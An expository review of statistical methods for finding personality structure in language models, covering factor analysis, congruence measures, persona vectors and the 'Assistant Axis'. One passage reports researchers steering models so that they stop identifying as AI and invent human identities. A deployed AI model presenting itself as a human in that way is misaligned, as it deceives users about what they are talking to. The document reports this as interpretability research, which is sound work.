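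Ipsatising means subtracting each person's own average from their scores, much as John and colleagues do to correct for people who agree with everything. It can change which component comes first. In the four-adjective example, all of the words are favourable, so ipsatising removes the first component, and the contrast between lively and kind becomes the largest. Ipsatising does less damage when a list balances favourable and unfavourable words, because a person whom raters consider good all round will score high on the favourable words and low on the unfavourable ones, so their average will be close to other people's. The ratings of 435 adjectives were already ipsatised when Cutler and Condon received them.

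### How many axes to keep

A table with 240 columns can have up to 240 components, most of them not worth keeping. The oldest rule in common use, the Kaiser criterion, keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which means they account for more variance than a single word does. It keeps two components for the four adjectives, which seems right. But in any finite sample, even unrelated columns correlate a little by chance, and PCA finds the combinations of columns where these chance correlations produce the most variance. Even a table of pure noise will therefore have some eigenvalues above 1.

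Parallel analysis allows for this by measuring how large the eigenvalues of noise would be. The researcher fills a table of the same size with random numbers, calculates its eigenvalues, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. They then keep a component from the real data only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the random eigenvalues in the same position. For the third component, the comparison is with the third-largest eigenvalue from each random table.

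The two rules gave different results in *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of a 25-item Arabic questionnaire on problematic personality traits. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, high enough for the Kaiser criterion. But 95 percent of the random eigenvalues in that position were below 1.33, so parallel analysis kept only four factors. The researchers extracted five anyway, because the theory behind the questionnaire had five, and the items mostly loaded as predicted. This is reasonable when translating an established questionnaire. It would be weak evidence that there are five traits, since the researchers set the number of factors themselves.

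*Algorithmic jingle jungle* recommends combining several criteria to choose the number of factors. Another useful check is to extract one component, then two, then three, and see whether the earlier ones change. Cutler and Condon did this with the human ratings, rotating at each step. After the first two or three components, adding more hardly changed the existing ones. The three-component solution matched agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness from the full Big Five almost perfectly. They conclude that these first three dimensions are sturdier than the last two, neuroticism and openness. So even in humans, whether the Big Five replicate depends on the trait.

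### Comparing one set of axes with another

To decide whether a factor in one study is the same as a factor in another, psychologists usually calculate Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the two lists of loadings on the same words, it is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings. It is 1 when the loadings are proportional, 0 when the lists are at right angles, and −1 when the loadings are proportional with opposite signs. By the usual convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the two factors are effectively equal.

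For the four adjectives, an ideal extraversion factor would have loadings of (1, 1, 0, 0). The unrotated first component has a congruence of 0.71 with this target, well below the threshold for even fair similarity. The rotated axis has a congruence of 0.99. Both axes come from the same data and lie in the same plane, so a low congruence may mean only that the axes are unrotated.

The thresholds are rules of thumb. They came from comparing the coefficient with experts' opinions of which factors were similar, according to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports general agreement that factors with a coefficient below 0.80 don't match, but describes everything from 0.80 to 1 as a huge grey area.

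Congruence also tends to be high when most loadings have the same sign, because, unlike an ordinary correlation, it doesn't subtract the average loading. Two general factors on which every word loads positively will therefore look similar even if their strongest words are different. In one example that Lovik and colleagues cite, a factor's loadings were all positive, and however they were shuffled among the items, their congruence with the original could not fall below 0.67. A high congruence between the general factors of humans and models is thus weaker evidence of similarity than the same figure for a later factor.

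Researchers also have to match factors across samples before comparing them, since their order can change from one sample to the next. Lovik and colleagues analysed Big Five questionnaires from 4,460 families in Flanders, drawing 1,000 samples with one member from each family. The samples overlapped heavily because nearly half of the families had only one member in the data, yet in 449 samples the five factors came out in a different order than in the first. The third factor in one study can easily be a different trait from the third factor in another.

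When two studies' axes may differ only in direction, a researcher can rotate one set to match the other as closely as possible. This is called Procrustes rotation. If A contains the loadings from one study and B contains those from the other, the method finds the rotation Q, possibly with some axes reversed, that minimises the sum of the squared differences between AQ and B. The Procrustes fit measures how small the remaining differences are.

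In the four-adjective example, A is the table of unrotated loadings, and B has loadings of 1 and 0 for ideal extraversion and agreeableness. Procrustes rotation finds the 45-degree turn. Each of the eight loadings then misses its target by 0.11, and the squared differences add up to only 0.10. The method is useful for testing whether two studies share a plane, but it fits the loadings to a known target, and with more axes it is more likely to find a match by chance. A researcher should therefore shuffle the word labels of one study, repeat the rotation many times, and check that the real fit is clearly better than the shuffled ones.

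The Mantel correlation compares two tables of similarities between the same words without using axes. It lists the entries above the diagonal in each table and correlates the two lists. Geng and colleagues' figure of 0.765 for human and model trait tables is a Mantel correlation. The tables can be compared even though one came from people's ratings and the other from activations, because both cover the same words.

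Each word appears in many pairs, so the entries in such a list aren't independent and the usual significance tests don't apply. Instead, researchers shuffle the words in one table, recalculate the correlation, and see how often it is as high as the real one. Four words are too few for this to work. If two studies both produced the table at the start of this section, their Mantel correlation would be 1. But 8 of the 24 possible orders of the words leave the table unchanged, so shuffling would also produce a correlation of 1 a third of the time.

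The Mantel correlation also ignores the overall level of the similarities. Suppose a language model has the same pattern as the human table, but with correlations of 0.9 within pairs and 0.5 between them. The Mantel correlation is still 1, even though the model distinguishes much less between being lively and being kind. Its first component accounts for 72.5 percent of the variance, compared with 50 percent in the human table.

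### When the subjects are language models

All these methods were designed for hundreds or thousands of human subjects. A researcher who applies them to 25 language models can get a result that looks clear but means very little.

The most tempting mistake is to count repeated runs as separate subjects, which makes correlations look more precise than they are. A researcher who asks 25 models the same questions 15 times each gets 375 rows, but they come from only 25 models, and each model usually gives similar answers every time. If two statements correlate at 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.48 with 375 independent subjects, but from about 0 to 0.69 with 25.

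Contreras gave each of the 375 rows in the main analysis a weight of 1/15 so that the sample would count as 25, which is the right sample size to report. But because every row has the same weight, the correlations and loadings are the same as they would be without weighting. Contreras also averaged each model's runs before the analysis, which removes the variation between runs, and found nearly identical factors. Neither weighting nor averaging adds any models to the sample. A second batch of runs from the same 25 models doesn't add any either, so finding the same factors there mainly shows that the models answer consistently.

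The number of items is a related problem. A set of 240 statements has 28,680 pairwise correlations, and if 25 models answered at random, roughly 1,400 of these would exceed 0.4 in size. The Kaiser criterion, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, is useless here. A random table with 25 rows and 240 columns has only 24 components with any variance, and their eigenvalues must add up to 240. They therefore average 10, and the rule would normally keep all of them.

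Parallel analysis works on a table of this shape only if the random tables have the right number of rows. With 25 rows and 240 columns, the largest random eigenvalue is typically around 17. With 375 rows it is only a little over 3, so a researcher who counts runs as subjects will set the threshold much too low and keep too many factors. Contreras got 19 factors from parallel analysis. He attributes the excess to weak secondary loadings and small factors produced by the method of questioning, but the repeated runs may also have contributed.

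The direction of an axis is more or less arbitrary. If a list of weights is an eigenvector, so is the same list with every sign reversed, and software may return either one. Researchers may also score a trait with two poles in opposite directions, one measuring warmth as warm minus cold and another as cold minus warm. Contreras had a factor whose negative end described refusal and caution, and reversed the scale so that high scores would mean a more guarded model.

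Reversing only some items is worse than reversing an entire factor, which is harmless if everyone knows about it. Suppose a second study of the four adjectives scores "talkative" backwards, so that a high score means quiet, and nobody notices. The word's loading on the rotated extraversion axis changes from 0.89 to −0.89. The axis's congruence with the extraversion target falls from 0.99 to 0, because the two large loadings cancel out. The Mantel correlation with the original table also falls from 1 to 0, so someone comparing the two studies would conclude that they had nothing in common.

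Lovik and colleagues propose replacing each product xᵢyᵢ in the numerator of Tucker's formula with its absolute value. For the miscoded adjective, this returns the congruence to 0.99. In their Flemish samples, the original and modified coefficients led to different matches in 3,923 cases, and the modified one was right in all but one. But Lovik and colleagues point out that the modified coefficient is only valid when each item loads mainly on a single factor. It gives a perfect 1 for the two unrotated components of the four adjectives, although they are at right angles and mean different things. It's safer to decide before the analysis which end of each trait is positive, and to use the same convention in both studies.

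Finally, researchers may find five factors because they looked for five. Contreras set aside the 19 factors suggested by parallel analysis, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five. He preferred it to the larger solutions because it retained the most statements, gave the most similar results in both halves of the runs, and was the easiest to interpret. But he did not consider two, three or four factors, so the analysis can't show that five is better than three. His factors don't resemble the Big Five, so he probably didn't rotate them towards a familiar answer. If a researcher extracts five components from a model and uses Procrustes rotation to turn them towards the human Big Five, they have assumed most of the conclusion before they report a high congruence.

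## Trait structure in the language a model has learned

A language model learns about personality only from text, so researchers can use one to find out how much of the familiar trait structure text contains. In the studies below, they analysed how a model processes trait words, without giving it a questionnaire or a role.

### Filling in the blanks

Cutler and Condon ran the most thorough study of this kind, which they released as a preprint in February 2022 and published in 2023. Their main model was Microsoft's DeBERTa, which fills in missing words and is not a chatbot. They gave it the same sentence with each of the 435 adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had asked people to rate. For "generous", the sentence was "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and generous personality".

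They never looked at which words the model would put in the blanks. Instead they used its activations there:

1. At each blank, DeBERTa computes a list of 1,024 numbers, from which it would normally work out which words are likely to fit.
2. Averaging the lists for the two blanks gives one list per adjective. A single blank would have favoured short, common words, because many adjectives take up two tokens.
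3. Correlating the lists for every pair of adjectives gives 94,395 correlations.
4. Principal component analysis reduces these correlations to a few axes.

Two adjectives correlate highly if they create similar expectations about the rest of the description. A "generous" person is probably also warm or kind, and much the same is true of a "sincere" person. In the human data, each adjective has a list of 899 ratings instead, and the correlations are calculated in the same way.

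The model's correlation had the same sign as the human one for 75.1 percent of the pairs. In most of the mismatches, the human correlation was too close to zero to be statistically significant. In 4.5 percent of all pairs, the human correlation was significant and the model's had the opposite sign. From this, Cutler and Condon conclude that about 96 percent of the significant correlations agreed in sign, which is too high. With 899 ratings, a correlation must reach about 0.086 to pass their significance test, and the median was 0.069, so fewer than half passed. At least 9 percent of the significant correlations therefore had the wrong sign. This is still good agreement for a model that had seen none of the ratings.

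The table shows the first five unrotated components and their congruence with the unrotated components of the human ratings.

| Component | Adjectives with large loadings | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amiable, sincere, generous, kind, intelligent | 0.89 |
| 2 | impetuous, excitable, rambunctious; at the other end sedate, restrained, reserved | 0.79 |
| 3 | exacting, strict, decisive; at the other end lax, gullible, naive | 0.79 |
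| 4 | introspective, philosophical, emotional; at the other end boastful | weak |
| 5 | nonchalant, concise, vague, direct | weak |

Cutler and Condon relate the first three components to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. By the usual convention, 0.89 is fair similarity and 0.79 falls just short of fair. The resemblance is still visible in the words, and the figures rose to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81 when Cutler and Condon combined eight different sentences. The third component is the loosest match in meaning. Its low end includes "gullible" and "naive", so it seems to be as much about being hard to fool as about being organised.

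DeBERTa sometimes captured a word's meaning better than the student raters did. The words closest to "transparent" in the human ratings were "animated", "gossipy" and "meek", so some of the raters probably didn't know what it meant when applied to a person. DeBERTa placed it near words such as "candid", "frank" and "truthful". But DeBERTa also put "weariless" next to "lethargic", which is nearly its opposite.

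### Why neuroticism and openness are missing

In DeBERTa, the fourth component mixes neuroticism and openness, and neither trait has a component of its own. Only seven of the 435 adjectives load mainly on the fifth component.

Cutler and Condon had tried numerous models and sentences before choosing these, so they checked how much the choices mattered. Seven of the eight sentences they tested, which included ones about in-laws, an arch-enemy and a girl growing up, gave the same first three components. So did word lists ranging from 83 terms to the 17,913 distinct terms in Allport and Odbert's list. The choice of model mattered more. Of 18 models, the large, recent ones came closest to the human results, while one trained to detect toxic comments produced little more than a single factor. None of the 18 produced a separate component for neuroticism or openness.

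A larger model might do better. Size helped among these 18, and all of them are tiny compared with the models behind current chatbots. The sentence may also be partly responsible, because it is about what other people say about someone, and worrying is easy to hide. But the fourth and fifth components remained unstable when the sentence began "I tend to be" instead. These two traits are also the least stable in the human ratings, so the model may be reproducing a real weakness in the vocabulary. Cutler and Condon conclude that the case for counting neuroticism and openness among the broadest dimensions now looks weaker, though they still consider both well established as traits.

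One of their side experiments shows how easily a component can reflect something other than personality. They gave XLM, a multilingual model, the adjectives in English and in Spanish translation and analysed all the words together. The largest component separated the English words from the Spanish ones.

### A general factor of desirability

DeBERTa's first component may be broader than agreeableness. "Intelligent" loads on it almost as strongly (0.77) as "kind" (0.78), and the two traits have little in common except that people approve of both. In all 18 models, the human factors for neuroticism and openness were also closer to the first component than to any other. One would expect this if the models distinguished these traits mainly by how desirable they are.

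*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) tested for such a dimension using large language models and three sets of trait words from classic studies. It found a general factor running from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits, which correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's ratings. The correlation must be across words, since a model's table contains no people. The general factor in the text therefore accounts for about three quarters (0.86² ≈ 0.74) of the variation in how strongly words load on the human one. The result held across different prompts and statistical methods.

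Psychologists have long argued about the general factor in people. *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021) cites numerous studies and meta-analyses in which traits correlate in a way that produces one. The result from text slightly supports the view that the human factor mostly reflects flattering ratings, because a very similar factor can appear when nobody is rating anyone. But people wrote the text, much of it about other people. If kind people also tend to be reliable and calm, writers will have noticed, and a model could learn the same factor from accurate descriptions.

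### Reading traits from stories

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, report finding all five traits. Their main model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. For each of 208 personal stories, they asked the model for a single adjective to describe the writer's personality, then calculated the log-probability that it would answer with each of 100 adjectives. When an adjective had several tokens, they added the tokens' log-probabilities together. "Sophisticated", for example, has four.

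Some adjectives are much more common than others. "Introverted" had an average log-probability of −5.7 and "unenvious" averaged −20.0, so "introverted" was typically more than a million times as likely. To remove this difference, Suh and colleagues subtracted each adjective's average across the stories from its score for each story. If "unenvious" scores −18 for one story and −22 for another, subtracting its average of −20 gives +2 and −2, and the table shows which story the word suits better.

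They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits the centred table X into three parts:

X = UΣVᵀ

U contains each story's position on the components, V contains the adjectives' weights, and Σ contains the singular values, whose squares are proportional to the components' variances. The components are the same as those from a principal component analysis that doesn't divide each adjective's log-probabilities by their standard deviation, so adjectives whose log-probabilities vary more have more influence on the components.

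The first five components explained 74.3 percent of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched them to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order.

The design made this outcome likely. The 100 adjectives are Goldberg's markers for the five factors, and a list with five groups of similar words tends to produce five large components, as in the earlier example of 100 favourable words.

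The stories were also designed around the Big Five. GPT-4 wrote them for an earlier project, under instructions to be, for example, extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. The project removed stories that mentioned the traits openly. It used all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the five traits, so the simulated writers differ by design in exactly five ways. The Big Five usually appear in human ratings only after rotation, so their appearance here without rotation is a little suspicious.

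The experiment does show that Llama can work out the instructions from the stories. Suh and colleagues used only the sign of each component to guess whether GPT-4's instructions for a held-out story had asked for the high or low end of the trait. They were right 79 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 73 percent for conscientiousness to 90 percent for extraversion.

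The adjectives match the traits less closely than the stories do. The strongest adjective on the extraversion component is "careless". The top three on the openness component are "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn", and a researcher who didn't know about the instructions might well have called the component withdrawal.

The first five components explain 74.3 percent of the variance in Llama's judgments, but only 22.4 percent in Saucier and Goldberg's human ratings. This doesn't mean the Big Five describe Llama's judgments three times better than they describe people, because Suh and colleagues used hand-picked words, stories written for the study and a single judge, while the human study had hundreds of raters who disagreed with one another.

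Suh and colleagues also tested chat versions of the models, which could have shown whether post-training changes the structure. But their figures for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the unrelated Mixtral 8x22B are identical to three decimal places on every trait, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Clusters of trait words

Other researchers have sorted trait words into clusters using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words or sentences with similar uses close together. A method called k-means then divides the words into a chosen number of clusters, so that each word is close to the average of its cluster.

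In *Embedded Personalities*, Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025) did this with Word2Vec, an older kind of model that gives each word the same embedding in every sentence. They found that 100 adjectives fell most naturally into five clusters, which resembled the Big Five. But they had chosen 20 adjectives for each of those five traits. Half came from Tupes and Christal's study, and ChatGPT-4o supplied the other half when asked for Big Five adjectives. If they had chosen words for the six HEXACO traits, they might have found six clusters.

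Even with a list chosen this way, the clusters may not match the traits well. Müller (2026), in *Semantic Factor Analysis*, used Word2Vec embeddings of 50 Big Five markers, ten for each trait. On average, only 52 percent of the words in a cluster belonged to the trait it was meant to represent, and for agreeableness the figure was 30 percent. The average rose to 62.5 percent when Müller multiplied each word's embedding by the average answer that 55 participants had given to the matching questionnaire item. It's unclear why this helped, since an average answer shows how strongly people endorsed an item, but not which items the same people endorsed together.

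Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, avoided the problem of a hand-picked list by using 2,818 trait adjectives, which they converted to vectors with a sentence-embedding model. They did not find the Big Five. Their tightest cluster contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which are all unflattering but also all start with a negative prefix. When they sorted the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO inventory into five clusters, none matched extraversion, although it is one of the clearest dimensions in DeBERTa.

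The conflict with Cutler and Condon probably comes largely from method. Factor analysis can treat "talkative" and "quiet" as opposite ends of one axis. K-means puts the two words in different clusters if their embeddings are far apart, or in the same cluster if the embeddings are close because people use the words in similar sentences. Neither outcome looks like extraversion, because k-means has no axis with opposite ends. Cutler and Condon's sentence also makes clear that the adjective describes a person, which rules out irrelevant meanings. Bouguettaya and Stuart are right that not every set of embeddings shows trait structure, but it does appear when researchers ask about people and use a method that allows for opposites.

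### From vocabulary to behaviour

Together, these studies are good evidence that text contains at least three of the broad dimensions found in human ratings. The largest of these is mostly about being a good person. The evidence for all five dimensions is weak because it comes from studies that built in the five traits from the start.

Abdurahman et al. (2023) used this structure to predict how people would answer questionnaire items that nobody had yet rated. They combined embeddings of the items with the same people's answers to other items. The predictions were about as accurate as those of human judges who had an incentive to be accurate.

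It is less clear what we can learn about people from this structure. Cutler and Condon conclude that most of what raters' answers have in common comes from relations between the meanings of words. Although this resembles the systematic distortion hypothesis, they reject the comparison. They argue that the lexical hypothesis always implied that ratings and word meanings would share a structure, and that much of the remaining variation in the ratings probably comes from real differences between individuals. Their data fit this view but can't rule out distortion, because a model trained on people's mistaken descriptions would show the same match.

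None of these studies measured how a model itself behaves. DeBERTa only fills in blanks and has no default Assistant character to describe. Llama read stories and judged their writers. A model can learn that generous people are usually kind without itself being more generous in the conversations where it is kinder.

A chat model's behaviour could even vary along completely different dimensions from those in its vocabulary for people. Suppose its developers have trained it to be equally kind to everyone, but it gives some users two-word answers and others long essays full of caveats. Its behaviour would then vary mainly in length and caution, which few trait words describe, and not in kindness, which is central to its vocabulary for people. *Personality Without Persons?* gave Big Five questionnaires to 244 models and did not recover the five factors from their answers, which is some sign of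 such a gap between vocabulary and behaviour.

The trait structure in text is more likely to matter when a model plays a character. To write a convincing miser or saint, the model has to use what it has learned about which traits go together, so its characters should differ in goodness, liveliness and discipline. Geng and colleagues found that a model's trait directions resemble volunteers' impressions of fictional characters, which suggests that this is at least partly true.

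## Extracting role and trait directions from activations

A model's activations differ when it portrays a miser from when it portrays a saint, so researchers can look for trait structure in the activations. They usually find one direction for each trait or role and then analyse the directions together. Two large studies from 2026 using this approach produced quite different maps.

### The contrastive method

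Both studies build on a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A model answers the same questions in two contrasting ways, and the researcher subtracts its average activation in one case from its average in the other. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the method to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
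2. Qwen answered each dilemma ten times, five times with an instruction that encouraged altruism and five times with one that encouraged the opposite.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored less than 50.
4. They recorded Qwen's activations for the remaining answers and averaged them over all the tokens in each answer.
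5. They subtracted the average for the non-altruistic answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

Both sets of answers deal with the same dilemmas, so activation differences due to topics such as charity or coworkers mostly cancel out. The scoring step removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction.

The method assumes that a trait and its opposite lie at two ends of a line, which may not be true. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen by adding the altruism direction to its activations while it generated text. In a game where the model receives $100 and decides how much to give away, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting the direction made Qwen only slightly more selfish, and subtracting a lot of it made Qwen more generous again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. They also point out that Qwen may be self-interested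 by default, which would leave it little room to become more so.

What researchers subtract therefore matters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of Chen and colleagues as comparing prompts that encourage a trait with prompts that discourage it. Geng and colleagues describe it as comparing the trait with a neutral state. The two comparisons give the same direction only if the neutral state lies on the line between the encouraged and discouraged states.

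Directions for bad characters are also harder to extract, because chat models tend to avoid portraying them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a version of the method on 240 traits and dropped the filter whenever fewer than five responses passed it on either side, which happened only for "evil".

### Which layer to read

The residual stream has a different value after each layer, so the method gives a separate direction for every layer. In Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Sun and Zhang used layer 20, where steering had stable and interpretable effects. Geng and colleagues, who also studied a Qwen 2.5-7B model, compared its trait table with the human one at many layers and found the best match at layer 20 for all three kinds of prompt they tried. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the same layer in this model for unrelated traits, so the peak is probably not due to chance, although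 reporting the result from the best layer slightly overstates the match.

Layer 20 is a little over two thirds of the way through the model, which roughly agrees with results from other models. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of three 32-layer models on statements that fit a persona and statements that don't, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" for extraversion. The activations for the two kinds of statement were furthest apart in the final third of the layers.

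For the Big Five statements in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from about 0.4 in an early layer to about 27 in the last. This overstates the change in separation, because every layer adds to the residual stream and activations tend to get larger in later layers. The silhouette score doesn't depend on scale, and is close to 1 when groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. It rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 to about 0.80, so even the early layer separated the statements fairly well.

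These results may not apply to a model that is playing a character. Cintas and colleagues used the activation at the last token of a statement the model had read, while Sun and Zhang averaged over all the tokens of a response the model had written. The best layer may also differ from trait to trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) combines directions from several layers, giving more weight to those that best separate high from low levels of the trait.

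### 275 roles in three models

Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive mind. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 responses for each role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would presumably answer differently.

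GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the model was fully playing the role, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses to get a role vector. They subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one and ran a principal component analysis.

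A few components accounted for most of the differences between roles. It took 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. PCA gives more weight to activation numbers that vary over a wide range. If a few such numbers dominate in one model, its characters will seem to vary along fewer dimensions, so these counts don't show that Llama's characters are almost five times as varied as Gemma's.

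The role components explain less of the variation in activations in ordinary use, accounting for 19.4 to 33.6 percent of it in 18,777 responses to real chat messages. Most of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the responses.

The table shows three of the roles closest to each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
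| 1 | bohemian, trickster, bard; at the other end engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster; at the other end evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith; at the other end reviewer, tutor, consultant |
| 2 | chef, bartender, playwright; at the other end synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, purist; at the other end procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, swarm, hive; at the other end teenager, amateur, fool |
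| 3 | archaeologist, collector, composer; at the other end teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath; at the other end hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger; at the other end robot, mathematician, virus |

Each model has its own activation space, so Lu and colleagues couldn't compare directions in different models number by number. Instead, they measured how closely every role vector lined up with a component in each model, and correlated these measurements across roles. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to theirs.

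Only the first component is clearly common to all three models. It runs from dramatic or supernatural characters to professionals who write reports. Lu and colleagues say they named the components by reading the lists of roles, and they put question marks after all their labels for the third component.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also had each model answer the 240 questions as its default self, and located the average activation on each component. They measured how far this average was from the nearer end of the range that the roles covered, with 0 being the end and 0.5 the middle. The distance was 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on each of the next nine. The default Assistant is therefore an extreme character on the first component but fairly ordinary on the others.

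The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors, which use only responses in which the model fully played the role.

A toy example shows how this axis is related to the first component. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first for how theatrical the writing is and the second for how warm it is. The model plays four roles:

| Role | Theatricality | Warmth |
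|---|---|---|
| Warm bard | 8 | 2 |
| Cold bard | 8 | −2 |
| Warm clerk | 0 | 2 |
| Cold clerk | 0 | −2 |

The average role is at (4, 0). Each role differs from it by 4 in theatricality and by 2 in warmth, so theatricality is the first component, with 16 / (16 + 4) = 80 percent of the variance. If the default Assistant is at (0, 2), like the warm clerk, the Assistant Axis is

(0, 2) − (4, 0) = (−4, 2).

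This direction points mainly towards plainer writing, but also towards warmth. Its cosine with the plain end of the first component is 4 / √20 = 0.89, so the two directions are similar but not identical.

In the three real models, the cosine was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, which is very close in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. The axis could still contain other things.

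Any model has an Assistant Axis in this sense, because its default activation never exactly equals the average over roles. More surprisingly, the axis lies close to the first component, the direction along which roles differ most. An exception is Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three models, where the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the axis directly instead of relying on that component.

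The way the role vectors were built may also have made this component larger. A single role could produce two vectors, one averaged over responses that fully played the role and one over responses in which the model still identified as an AI. There were 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen, so at least 102 of the 275 roles appear twice in Llama's analysis and at least 188 in Qwen's. The two versions of a role differ mainly in how much the model still sounds like the Assistant, so including many such pairs adds variance along that direction. Repeating the analysis with only one version of each role would show whether this matters much.

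### Steering a model out of its default role

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects which character a model adopts. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. A model usually accepts a role like this while still identifying as an AI, for example by offering legal advice as a language model. They used four system prompts for each role and asked five questions, including "Who are you?" and "What is your name?". They added or subtracted the axis at a middle layer while the model answered.

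When Lu and colleagues steered the three models away from the Assistant, all of them became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, normally gave its own name and the company that developed it. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, while Gemma tended to use names that would suit software. Llama was the most likely to take on a new identity of any kind, split about evenly between human and nonhuman. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

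This is good evidence that the axis influences whether a model presents itself as an AI, but it doesn't show that everything people associate with a helpful assistant lies along that axis. The mystical prose might be how the model portrays whatever lies at the far end of the axis, or it might come from pushing the activations outside their usual range. Sun and Zhang found that strong steering with their altruism direction also produced grandiose language, along with occasional switches between English and Chinese.

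### Traits instead of roles

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as methodical, flippant and bitter. For each trait, they used five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. They subtracted the average activation for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging ones, much as Sun and Zhang did for altruism.

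Trait vectors varied along even fewer dimensions than role vectors. Gemma and Qwen needed four components to explain 70 percent of the variance, and Llama needed seven. The trait results were also more similar across models, with all correlations between models on the first three components at least 0.70.

In Gemma and Qwen, the first trait component ran from words such as "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "mercurial" and "edgy". In Llama, it ran from "diplomatic" and "supportive" to "petty" and "bitter". Lu and colleagues think this component also reflects how much a character resembles the Assistant. It looks like the general factor of desirability that other researchers have found in text, but the undesirable end also includes "whimsical" and "goofy", which most people wouldn't consider vices. However, developers might well discourage those traits in a chatbot.

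The second component ran from analytical to intuitive traits in Qwen and Llama, and from understated to expansive ones in Gemma. The third roughly contrasted approachable characters with learned ones in all three models. These components may resemble parts of the Big Five, but none corresponds neatly to a single Big Five trait.

### Does post-training create these dimensions?

Lu and colleagues had the base model of Gemma 2 27B read the chat version's responses, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. They could compare the two sets directly because post-training changes the base model's weights but not its architecture.

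The result suggests that pre-training had already produced most of these dimensions. But the base model only read the texts, so it may distinguish a bard from an engineer by the words on the page. This doesn't show that it would write the two characters the way the other model does. The role vectors themselves had cosines above 0.99 between the two models, but this may be weak evidence, because if the vectors still included the average activation, they would all be similar whatever the role.

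In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models. These models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

When Lu and colleagues steered towards the Assistant, the narrators more often had supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often with words for agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "helpful". Changes in other traits differed between the two models, with words for extraversion and neuroticism becoming rarer in Gemma and words for openness in Llama. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful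 human characters in the pre-training text, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

### 385 traits and the human ratings

Lu and colleagues' study includes no human ratings, so it can't show whether people would organise the same characters similarly. Geng and colleagues designed their study around that comparison. The volunteers had rated the 2,000 fictional characters on a website, using sliding scales between opposites such as "cowardly" and "brave". About 77 million ratings remained after filtering.

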